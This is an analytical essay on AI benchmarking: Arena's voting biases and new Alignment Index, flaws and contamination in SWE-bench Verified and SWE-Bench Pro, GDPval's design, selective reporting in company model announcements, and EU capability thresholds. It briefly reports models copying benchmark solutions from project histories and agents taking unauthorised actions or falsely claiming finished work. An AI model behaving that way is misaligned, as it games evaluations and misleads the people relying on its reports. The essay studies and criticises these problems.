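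Arena still applies such a correction, but it can take away points a model deserved. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

The blogger ascl1u tried to predict Arena votes from only the surface features of the answers, which explained about 4% of the variation in votes. Word count was again the best predictor, and extra bullet points slightly reduced a model's chances of winning. Even an effect this small can change the rankings, because the leading models are close together and a steady preference for longer answers remains after most of the randomness in single votes cancels out over thousands of battles.

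The same analysis found that a score for flattery did not significantly predict which model won. This is some evidence against the common suspicion that models climb the leaderboard by flattering people. But it is only one informal analysis, and a single score could miss subtler flattery, such as going along with a user's mistaken assumption.

The result also depends on who votes and what they ask. Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 20th on Arena but was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers pay for access to many models. Those developers had to deal with the consequences of the model's work, whereas an Arena voter can leave after one answer.

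Arena keeps finding new biases. In March 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if one of their maker's models had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both. It deserves credit for disclosing such problems, which outsiders would have struggled to find.

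In June 2026 it added a leaderboard for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Besides votes, this leaderboard uses signs of success or failure, such as whether users download the files an agent makes. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a job. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the index's first results, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

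A voter could easily miss an agent's false claim that the work is done, so these measures can catch failures that preference votes reward. But the measures also give Arena's staff more control, because someone has to define each failure and decide how much it matters. Until September 2026, for example, the score for following users' corrections rewarded an agent for fixing a mistake but not for avoiding one. Arena changed that formula, and two weeks later it changed another formula and brought in an AI judge to decide which failed commands were the agent's fault. Both changes look like improvements. Arena promised to publish the recalculated scores, but outsiders would need the users' sessions to check the judgments behind them.

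## SWE-bench Verified and GDPval: OpenAI's tests of paid work

Visitors to Arena may vote for a bad answer that looks good, but a tester can run a computer program to see whether it crashes. This makes programming a convenient way to check whether AI can do paid work. OpenAI has promoted two tests of such work. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair software, and in GDPval, they do office tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and it published no result for either test when it launched GPT-6 Astra that September.

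### How SWE-bench checks a repair

Programmers keep a great deal of free software on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a fault in a project. Someone then proposes a change to the code, often with new tests that show the fault is fixed. *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) at Princeton and the University of Chicago, turned these repairs into a benchmark. The researchers started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported fault and came with at least one test that failed before the repair and passed after it.

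The model gets the bug report and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It writes a change without seeing the tests, and a program then runs them. For example, if a calendar program crashes on 29 February, one hidden test might enter that date while 50 others check that ordinary dates still work. A change that stops the crash but breaks one ordinary date gets no credit. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45.

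### Why OpenAI made its own version

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a test that understated their ability could make them look safer than they were. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI showed that some tasks were close to impossible. In one task, users had complained that a program ignored an option called "copy". The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

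With help from the benchmark's original makers, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024. Its model GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new test, up from 16% on the original.

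OpenAI appears to have improved the university's test, although the doubling of its own model's score after the edits is a reason for suspicion. It published every reviewer's judgments, and scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones. The edited test still covered a narrow sample of a programmer's job, since the reviewers expected 196 of the 500 repairs to take less than 15 minutes and only 45 to take more than an hour.

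### From sales presentations to retirement

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that "the labs love to list" when they release models. Customers also saw the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found they routinely used outside benchmark scores when choosing a model. He also imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a supplier's slides and reorganises a team around it.

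On February 23, 2026, OpenAI told developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one of which was that many of the hidden tests were still faulty. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one required a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task description didn't include.

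That makes about 82 flawed tasks out of the full 500. If all of them were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model already had 80.9%, so the test had little room left to measure progress. OpenAI audited only tasks that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. An audit like this finds good repairs that fail the tests but can miss bad repairs that pass, so its results will tend to make models look better than their scores.

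The other reason was contamination, which OpenAI had warned about in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only", which the task didn't mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task and its solution from the task's label alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were affected, so readers can't tell how much of the 80.9% came from memory.

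OpenAI deserves some credit for exposing faults in its own test and memorisation in its own model. But it gave up little by doing so, because a test loses most of its value as an advertisement once all the leading models score near the maximum. Outsiders seem to share OpenAI's opinion of the benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed".

### The replacement lasts less than five months

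OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a test owned by Scale AI, which sells training data and in which Meta holds a large stake. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent contamination by using projects whose licences might deter companies from training on them and buying private code from start-ups. The average solution in SWE-Bench Pro changes about 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files in the original SWE-bench.

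The benchmark has 731 public tasks, 858 that Scale AI keeps secret, and 276 based on start-ups' private code. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of the start-up tasks. Either the private code was harder or the models had already seen some of the public code. OpenAI still chose to report results on the public tasks, and recommended that others do the same.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public part |
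|---|---|---|
| Maker | University researchers and OpenAI | Scale AI |
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Rise in scores | 33.2% (August 2024) to 80.9% (February 2026) | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Flaws found by OpenAI | At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks audited | About 30% of all tasks |
| OpenAI's support ended | February 2026 | July 2026 |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks and that human engineers found 249.

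A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from tasks that OpenAI considered broken. Some of these were too easy to pass. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that the tests would accept an incomplete repair. Models may have passed other broken tasks by memorising the answers, and some models looked them up. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

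Other organisations had meanwhile come to rely on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for a public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* cited a general move away from SWE-bench Verified. In August, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) still reported a SWE-Bench Pro score, though its developers had altered the set-up to keep the model from finding the answers in those records.

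Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes the known faults, the checks for leaks and a second score on only the sound tasks. OpenAI's 2026 audits fall short of this because the company released its findings but not its verdict on each task, so others can't recalculate their scores without the broken tasks. He also notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it put a footnote about memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro score. The company knew of the problem by then but still advertised the score.

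### How OpenAI chose the work in GDPval

In its February post, OpenAI presented GDPval as a better model for future tests because professionals write its tasks in private. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) explain in *GDPval* how they chose the tasks.

To choose occupations for GDPval, OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, health care and finance. In each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. It had GPT-4o judge whether each task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation was digital. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn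 about $3 trillion a year.

Registered nurses qualified for GDPval, which shows how much its method depends on what counts as a task. The benchmark represents nursing with written work such as a care plan, so it can't test whether a model would notice that a patient had become confused.

People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI released 220 of them, five for each occupation.

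Despite its name, GDPval does not weight tasks by economic value. Concierges earn a total of $1.8 billion a year and general and operations managers earn $477 billion, but each occupation has five public tasks. If a model matches the professional on 60% of the managers' tasks and 20% of the concierges' tasks, its average for the two occupations is 40%. Weighted by total wages, the average would be almost 60%.

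### How professionals compared people with models

For the published scores, experts from the occupation being tested ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was done by a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts gave each model nine grades per task, three for each of three attempts. They could sometimes guess which model they were judging, because Claude tended to write in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

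Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval in 2025, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. GPT-5 scored 38.8%, according to CoinGeek. An updated presentation of *GDPval* at a 2026 conference put the best model at roughly 74%.

These percentages slightly favour the models because they count ties as wins. If a model and a professional are equally good and the experts call 20% of the comparisons ties, the model wins 40% and scores 60%. A score of 74% is still higher than an equally good model would get, unless nearly half of the comparisons were ties.

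Appearance also affects the results, as it does on Arena. Claude did better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text, and The Decoder suggests that neat layout may have swayed the experts. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5 to check its formatting carefully, its win rate rose by five percentage points. A client might reasonably prefer a tidy report, but the gain is weak evidence that the report is correct.

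At the launch, in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI said that models did the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts. It added that this left out the time people spend checking the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the time needed when a professional tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

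H is the professional's own working time, M the model's time, R the time needed to review the model's work, and w the model's win rate. For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, M about 4.5, R 109 and w 39%. T is then about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast, not 100 times. Using the model saves time only if its win rate is above 28%. The weaker GPT-4o would have slowed people down.

The estimate depends heavily on H, which the task writers reported themselves. Their median for the public tasks was five hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, gives a median of 2.34 hours. If the tasks took half as long and the review time stayed the same, the model would need a win rate of 56% to save any time. The formula also leaves out the harm that bad work can cause. Other experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing products catastrophic, meaning that using them could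 have caused serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis.

The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the public tasks with its own software and rates the models against one another instead of against people. In late November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by a Meta model with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error were about 25 points, so the three were effectively tied. No OpenAI model was in the top 15.

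### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, private data or talking to other people. Each task is a single request with full instructions, so a model never has to revise a brief after a client changes her mind or spend months on a project with colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of giving less detail by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

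The test also covers only part of office work. Its public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the government's database, which is why OpenAI claims to cover the majority of them. But they include only 208 of the 1,470 more specific tasks, or 14%. *Joules-to-GDP* presents 83 further tasks by the data company Snorkel AI, from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, such as environmental scientists. These tasks typically come with six reference files, compared with one for GDPval's.

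Choosing occupations by their wages also excludes unpaid work. Someone who cares for a sick parent at home earns no wage and adds nothing to GDP. If she were paid to care for a stranger's parent, her work would count toward GDP, but GDPval would still exclude most of it because it is physical. OpenAI took these boundaries from official statistics, which already left out unpaid care. It used them to decide what an intelligent machine should be able to do, although the statistics were not made for that purpose.

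### The circularity charge

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Its researchers wrote a leading test of such work, and the company sells employers products that do it. OpenAI's Tejal Patwardhan told Axios that testing models on real work was "a key way" to measure progress towards AGI (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025). OpenAI also invited its customers to contribute to later versions of the test.

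Critics argue that such a test can only confirm the definition behind it. If general intelligence means doing valuable work, and GDPval is taken to represent valuable work, then any improvement at office tasks counts as progress towards AGI. GDPval does not test whether a model can learn a new job from a colleague.

The best evidence for the charge is how OpenAI picked the occupations. It said it had set the 60% threshold to focus on occupations where AI could raise productivity most. This restricted the test to the work its products were most likely to suit. That choice is sensible for a company looking for customers, but it makes the test an unreliable measure of the whole economy. Suppose workers in mostly digital occupations earn 40% of all wages, and a model matches professionals on half of that work. The model can then do about 20% of paid work, measured by wages, which is far less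 than the "most" in OpenAI's charter.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that buyers and governments want to know whether AI is useful. A ministry preparing for job losses needs to know whether AI can write an audit report, regardless of how philosophers define intelligence. This is a good defence of GDPval as a test of office work, and OpenAI's researchers have moved towards that more modest description. In the conference version, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) changed "economically valuable tasks" in the abstract to "economically valuable knowledge-work tasks" but kept the title.

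There is also little sign that OpenAI rigged the test. Anyone can download the 220 public tasks, and *Joules-to-GDP* shows that outsiders have examined and extended them. The first published results put Anthropic's Claude ahead of GPT-5, and OpenAI's researchers had run Claude through Anthropic's own app so that it could use its best tools for making files. Rivals also accept the test. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Claude Fable 5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

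OpenAI's free automated grader for GDPval, which is based on GPT-5, agrees with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agree with one another 71% of the time. It agrees with the experts less often when it grades strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues report this, cite evidence that models often favour their own answers, and still recommend human graders. But grading by hand is expensive, so many outsiders will probably use the automated grader.

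These replies are convincing about favouritism but much less so about circularity. Because Anthropic, Google and Meta also sell models for office work, they have good reason to expose a test that favours OpenAI but little reason to object to a definition of intelligence that favours them all.

### Whether the tests changed what companies train for

When OpenAI launched GDPval, it said it had given an experimental version of GPT-5 extra training to see whether the model would score higher on the test, and it did. OpenAI did not say that it had sold this version or used the same training in later products.

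Software-repair tests have been linked to training from the start. Jimenez and colleagues released the original benchmark with 19,000 training tasks, which came from different projects to avoid contamination. In 2025 the SWE-bench team released SWE-smith, a resource for training software agents. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. The hidden tests suit this method because they can mark millions of attempts without human help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, recommends similar tasks for teaching models to explore code and plan repairs.

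GDPval is having a similar effect on a smaller scale. Snorkel AI sells a dataset, GDPval+, which it says extends the idea to harder and more interactive work. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), a paper on training environments for office agents, uses 201 of the public GDPval tasks to measure its models' progress.

This evidence shows that developers use the tests, and tasks modelled on them, in training. The claim that the tests turned companies towards coding and office work is an inference, and customer demand is a strong rival explanation. Companies were selling AI for both kinds of work before GDPval existed, and they would have trained for it without a benchmark. Only their internal records could show how much of the training they would have done anyway.

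The tests are more likely to have influenced details. In 2025 the experts marked GPT-5 down mainly for poor formatting. A year later OpenAI advertised that Astra had been trained specifically for professional work and produced polished documents, well-arranged slides and clear spreadsheets. This is consistent with GDPval having guided the training, but OpenAI could also have been responding to paying customers, who had presumably complained about the slides too.

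## What companies chose to report in 139 model announcements

OpenAI promoted SWE-bench Verified and GDPval for a time, then left both out of its announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The best check on whether this is typical of the industry is a dataset from Baack and colleagues, which records the 231 benchmarks that 11 major model builders highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025.

### How the researchers built the dataset

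Baack and colleagues picked model builders that did well on Chatbot Arena and appeared in a Stanford list of notable models. Seven are Western (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers read the announcements by hand. According to the documentation for their dataset, *benchmarking cultures 25*, a benchmark counted as highlighted only if the company named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. The companies highlighted no benchmarks in 27 of the 139 releases.

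The researchers then read what each benchmark's makers said it measured, sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories and compared those categories with the labels in the announcements. One researcher assigned the categories, and the other two reviewed them.

The dataset covers a single year and leaves out model cards, the technical documents that companies publish alongside their models, which often contain safety results. More fundamentally, it includes only scores that companies published. If a test is missing from an announcement, the model may have done badly on it, or the company may never have run it.

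### Who wrote the tests

Industry's lead over academia among the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% to 39.0% overall, was wider for benchmarks released in 2025, at 49.3% to 33.0%. Among Western authors of those benchmarks, industry's share was 64.5%. (The paper by Baack and colleagues describes this last figure as if it concerned benchmarks that Western companies cited, but the documentation defines it by where the authors came from.)

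These percentages are shares of individual authors, so large teams weigh more. If 40 company researchers write one test and three university teams of five write one each, industry has 73% of the authors but only a quarter of the tests.

The count also excludes the benchmark that AI companies used most widely, AIME 2025, because it has no research paper listing its authors' employers. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for American school students, and no AI company wrote it.

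Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 (16%) were made wholly or partly by a model builder that then reported its own model's score on them. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. About 53% of the 36 came out in 2025, compared with 28% of all the benchmarks, and Baack and colleagues conclude that companies increasingly make their own tests. One year of announcements is weak evidence of a trend, though they may be right. A test that only its maker uses probably disappears within a year or two, while a university test that many companies adopt stays in use. A smaller share of the older tests still reported in 2025 would then be company-made, even if companies had always made as many of their own.

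Industry's large share of authors may simply reflect how many of these researchers companies now employ. Finding out whether companies favour tests from industry would require counting authors across all new benchmarks, including those that no company cites. Industry and academia also overlap, since 21.8% of the 198 authors with more than one affiliation combined a university with a company.

### How little the announcements overlap

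A customer who wants to compare two models needs their scores on the same test. But 63.2% of the benchmarks were used by only one builder, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of releases, while the tenth most highlighted benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If companies chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and the tenth benchmark about 6%.

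Some of this lack of overlap is harmless. The 231 benchmarks include tests of translation, image editing and speech, which don't apply to many models. The dataset also treats AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 as separate tests, so it counts no overlap between a company that reported the 2024 test in January and one that reported the 2025 test in June. Even so, companies had plenty of room to choose tests that made their models look good.

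At least one company seems to have gone further. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was well placed, but he was describing one launch, and the dataset can't show how many others were like it. *GardenBench* (2026) also says that companies publish the benchmarks on which their models do well, but it partly relies on Baack and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence.

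Companies were also inconsistent about what the tests measured. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, xAI switched from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". The low figure overstates the problem, because programming does require reasoning, the label "text" doesn't exaggerate what the test measures, and companies sometimes gave a benchmark no label at all. But a reader who skims the headings could easily mistake one coding score for evidence of several abilities.

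In July 2025, FutureHouse published the errors it had found in Humanity's Last Exam, and more than 60% of the exam's mentions came after that. Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity. Companies clearly kept using the exam, but it was only six months old when the criticism appeared and still spreading, so it might have become even more popular otherwise.

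### What "general knowledge" covers

Almost three-quarters of announcements cited at least one of the most popular tests of general knowledge. Baack and colleagues examined five of them closely. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions that non-experts should be unable to answer even with a web search. MMMU combines university-level questions with images, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with six more wrong answers to choose from per question. Adding up the subjects they list gives these shares:

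| Test | Science, mathematics and engineering | Humanities and social sciences | Largest subject or group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | 0% | Chemistry, 47% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 82% | 9% | Mathematics, 41% |
| MMMU | 49% | 9% | Engineering, 26% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 21% | Mathematics and physics, 11% each |
| MMLU | 33% | 44% | Science and technology, 33% |

The comparison is rough because the tests group subjects differently. Humanity's Last Exam puts medicine with biology, for example, while MMMU lists it separately.

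Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions correctly and 50% of all others. It would score 90% on a test with the same mix of subjects as GPQA Diamond, 83% with the mix in Humanity's Last Exam and 63% with the mix in MMLU. A company could present any of these scores as a measure of the model's general knowledge. In 2025, Western builders used GPQA Diamond more widely than any other benchmark.

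Baack and colleagues say that these benchmarks mostly test science and technology, "especially math". Their claim about science and technology is better supported than their claim about math. If the five tests count equally, the average share of science, mathematics and engineering is 62%. Pooling the questions is misleading because MMLU has about 15,000 and GPQA Diamond about 200, yet each test appears in an announcement as a single score. In the pooled set of 42,208 questions, science and engineering together make up 42%, and mathematics makes up only 4,395 questions, or about 10%.

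The paper's figure of 41.7% for mathematics among the 15 most popular benchmarks is also too high, because it counts every general test as a mathematics test, even GPQA Diamond, which has no mathematics section. Four of the 15 are devoted to mathematics and three to coding, which is still a lot.

Some of the imbalance surely exists because scientific answers are easier to mark. A program can check a number, whereas two historians may disagree about an essay. But history and law can also be tested with multiple-choice questions, as MMLU did in 2020. MMLU-Pro deliberately moved away from "knowledge-heavy" subjects, such as history and law, and towards "reasoning-focused" ones, such as mathematics and physics, without defining reasoning. In practice the word came to mean what a physics problem requires, even though a lawyer also reasons when working out how an old ruling applies to a new case.

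GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam are designed to require reasoning by using questions that people can't look up. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficulty. The number of tendons attached to a hummingbird's bone may be very hard to find, but someone who has read it needs no reasoning to repeat it.

### A company's AGI scale as a test's goal

The MMMU and MMLU-Pro papers say their benchmarks are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a level from Google DeepMind's grid. The company's definition of AGI thus gave a goal to tests it had not written, an influence that counting authors would miss because university researchers led both projects. Google and its competitors then cited these tests in their announcements.

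Google DeepMind's researchers wanted an AGI test to show whether a system can learn new skills, ask for help or understand what other people are thinking. A fixed set of exam questions does little to show this. But the researchers' grid did not specify the tasks, so MMMU and MMLU-Pro could cover a broad range of university subjects and present this as progress towards Expert AGI.

It is less clear how much the definition changed the questions. MMLU-Pro grew out of MMLU, which appeared three years before the grid, and its makers could have written much the same test without mentioning AGI. A researcher may cite a fashionable goal in an introduction just to explain why the work matters.

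Baack and colleagues also see the influence of AGI in GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, though neither cites such a framework. Their case is reasonable for Humanity's Last Exam, which its makers originally planned to call "Humanity's Last Stand". Their case for GPQA Diamond is weaker. Its makers wanted questions for experiments on how people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do, and Baack and colleagues argue that a high score therefore suggests people can no longer oversee the model. Companies may have reported scores partly because they liked that suggestion, but GPQA Diamond was also short, difficult and easy to mark.

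### Where the safety results are

None of the 231 benchmarks tests for social bias or for resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to hijack the model that reads it. But the dataset does include SimpleQA, the eighth most popular benchmark, which tests whether models state facts correctly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts it as a test of responsible AI. The dataset also includes HealthBench, which partly concerns the safety of medical answers. Baack and colleagues' conclusion that companies' announcements leave safety unaddressed is therefore slightly too strong.

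Companies do publish some safety results in model cards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in how they reported results on chemical and biological risks in such documents. Desai and colleagues list bias results for three models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. BBQ was the only bias benchmark for two of them and one of two for the third. Because BBQ scores correlate more closely with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests, even these companies told readers little about bias.

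Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) checked which benchmark results companies had reported for seven leading models. Companies had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, and five of 63 on nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks. They could have used other safety tests, and HAI points out that they also test their models internally. But customers can't compare models on results that companies don't publish, or that each company measures in its own way.

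A larger study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It scored 186 release reports, including model cards, on seven subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. A report got 0 if it didn't mention an evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to interpret it. Companies averaged 0.56 and universities 0.77. Meta had described bias in detail for its first two Llama models but barely mentioned it for its most recent release. The study excluded dangers such as biological weapons, so it doesn't cover some of the companies' most serious safety work.

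Reuel and colleagues also conducted anonymous interviews with ten people who develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a shortage of staff and a lack of good tests for bias, which depends heavily on context. Ten interviews are a small sample, but they are better evidence of motive than the announcements.

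### How much saturation explains

Companies do need new tests often. Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of the benchmarks under two years old in their study were already saturated. A company that reported only old tests would have little evidence that its new model was better.

This explains why companies eventually drop a benchmark, but not why they replace it with different ones. Companies were also slow to drop some benchmarks, and MMLU still ranked tenth among those of 2025, five years after its release. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The omission is easy to defend because several leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, but the paper notes that cost or marketing strategy could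 also explain it. Indian models did best on these tests, so whatever the intent, their builders lost their most favourable comparison with the leading models.

The replacements also fit what the companies had begun to sell. All 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in the dataset came out in 2025. Over that year, companies highlighted agents' abilities more often, and mathematics, coding and general knowledge less often. Models had only recently become good enough to work as agents, so the companies would probably have wanted such tests anyway.

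Data for 2026 are still incomplete. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected benchmarks from five release reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies, and kept those that at least two reports cited. It assumes that a test is important evidence of capability if several developers chose it independently. Requiring two citations is a sensible way to exclude benchmarks that only one company favors, but it guards less well against a bias that all five share, such as a preference for tasks their products already do well. Five reports are also too few to show whether the overlap between announcements has grown since 2025.

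### Whether benchmarks are "narrative devices"

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies now use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements and more as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. This is a convincing description of the announcements, which are advertisements. The shifting labels, the many one-off tests and the missing bias results are what one would expect from companies trying to sell something.

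They also claim that the benchmarks often reveal less about a model's real performance than about its builder's aspirations. Their data can't support this, because they recorded which tests companies cited and did not check the scores. A company can choose a test for selfish reasons and still report an accurate result. Companies used the mathematics scores of 2025 and 2026 as advertising, but the models were also getting much better at mathematics.

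Selective reporting is a bigger problem when readers compare models. Suppose two companies each run 20 tests on equally good models, and each publishes only its model's five best results. Both models will look better than they are, and the two sets of published results may have no test in common. Outsiders could check how often this happens by running the tests that companies left out and seeing whether the models do worse on them. They could start with the 104 of the 139 models that anyone can download.

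## Who else could set the tests: governments, independent evaluators and law

Outsiders could run the tests that companies leave out of their announcements, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to do so. But if a high score on a test brings extra legal duties, a company may want a low score, even if it also wants a high one for its launch. OpenAI had reason to want both a high score and a low one on SWE-bench, which it used for safety checks as well as advertising.

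### How the EU identifies the most capable models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises whenever the leading models improve.

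AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, allows "indicators and benchmarks" as evidence of such capabilities but names none. The Act instead presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate that number is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on the same text takes 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

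A company can work out this number before it trains the model, and can't change it by preparing the model for a test. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, the review by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), cites research showing that improvements made after training can produce more capable models with less computing.

The European Commission can designate models below the threshold too. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria such as the size of the model and its training data, and the Commission mentions capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. The Commission can also change the threshold or add new ones.

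The JRC has published outside proposals for measuring capability more directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests combining many existing benchmarks using principal components analysis. The JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* explains that this method reduces the scores to a simpler measure of capability. It looks for weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and law, one sum can represent all three, and a single leaked test has less effect on the result.

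But if eight of the ten benchmarks are about mathematics and coding, the sum will mostly measure technical ability. The companies' preferences about what to test would then become part of a legal definition, even though no one in government chose them.

Other studies for the JRC look beyond capability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* proposes adding safety tests. Another study, described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes counting a model's users. A mediocre model with 300 million users could do widespread harm that no capability test would predict. But the number of users is little help in judging whether a single criminal could use the model to design a weapon.

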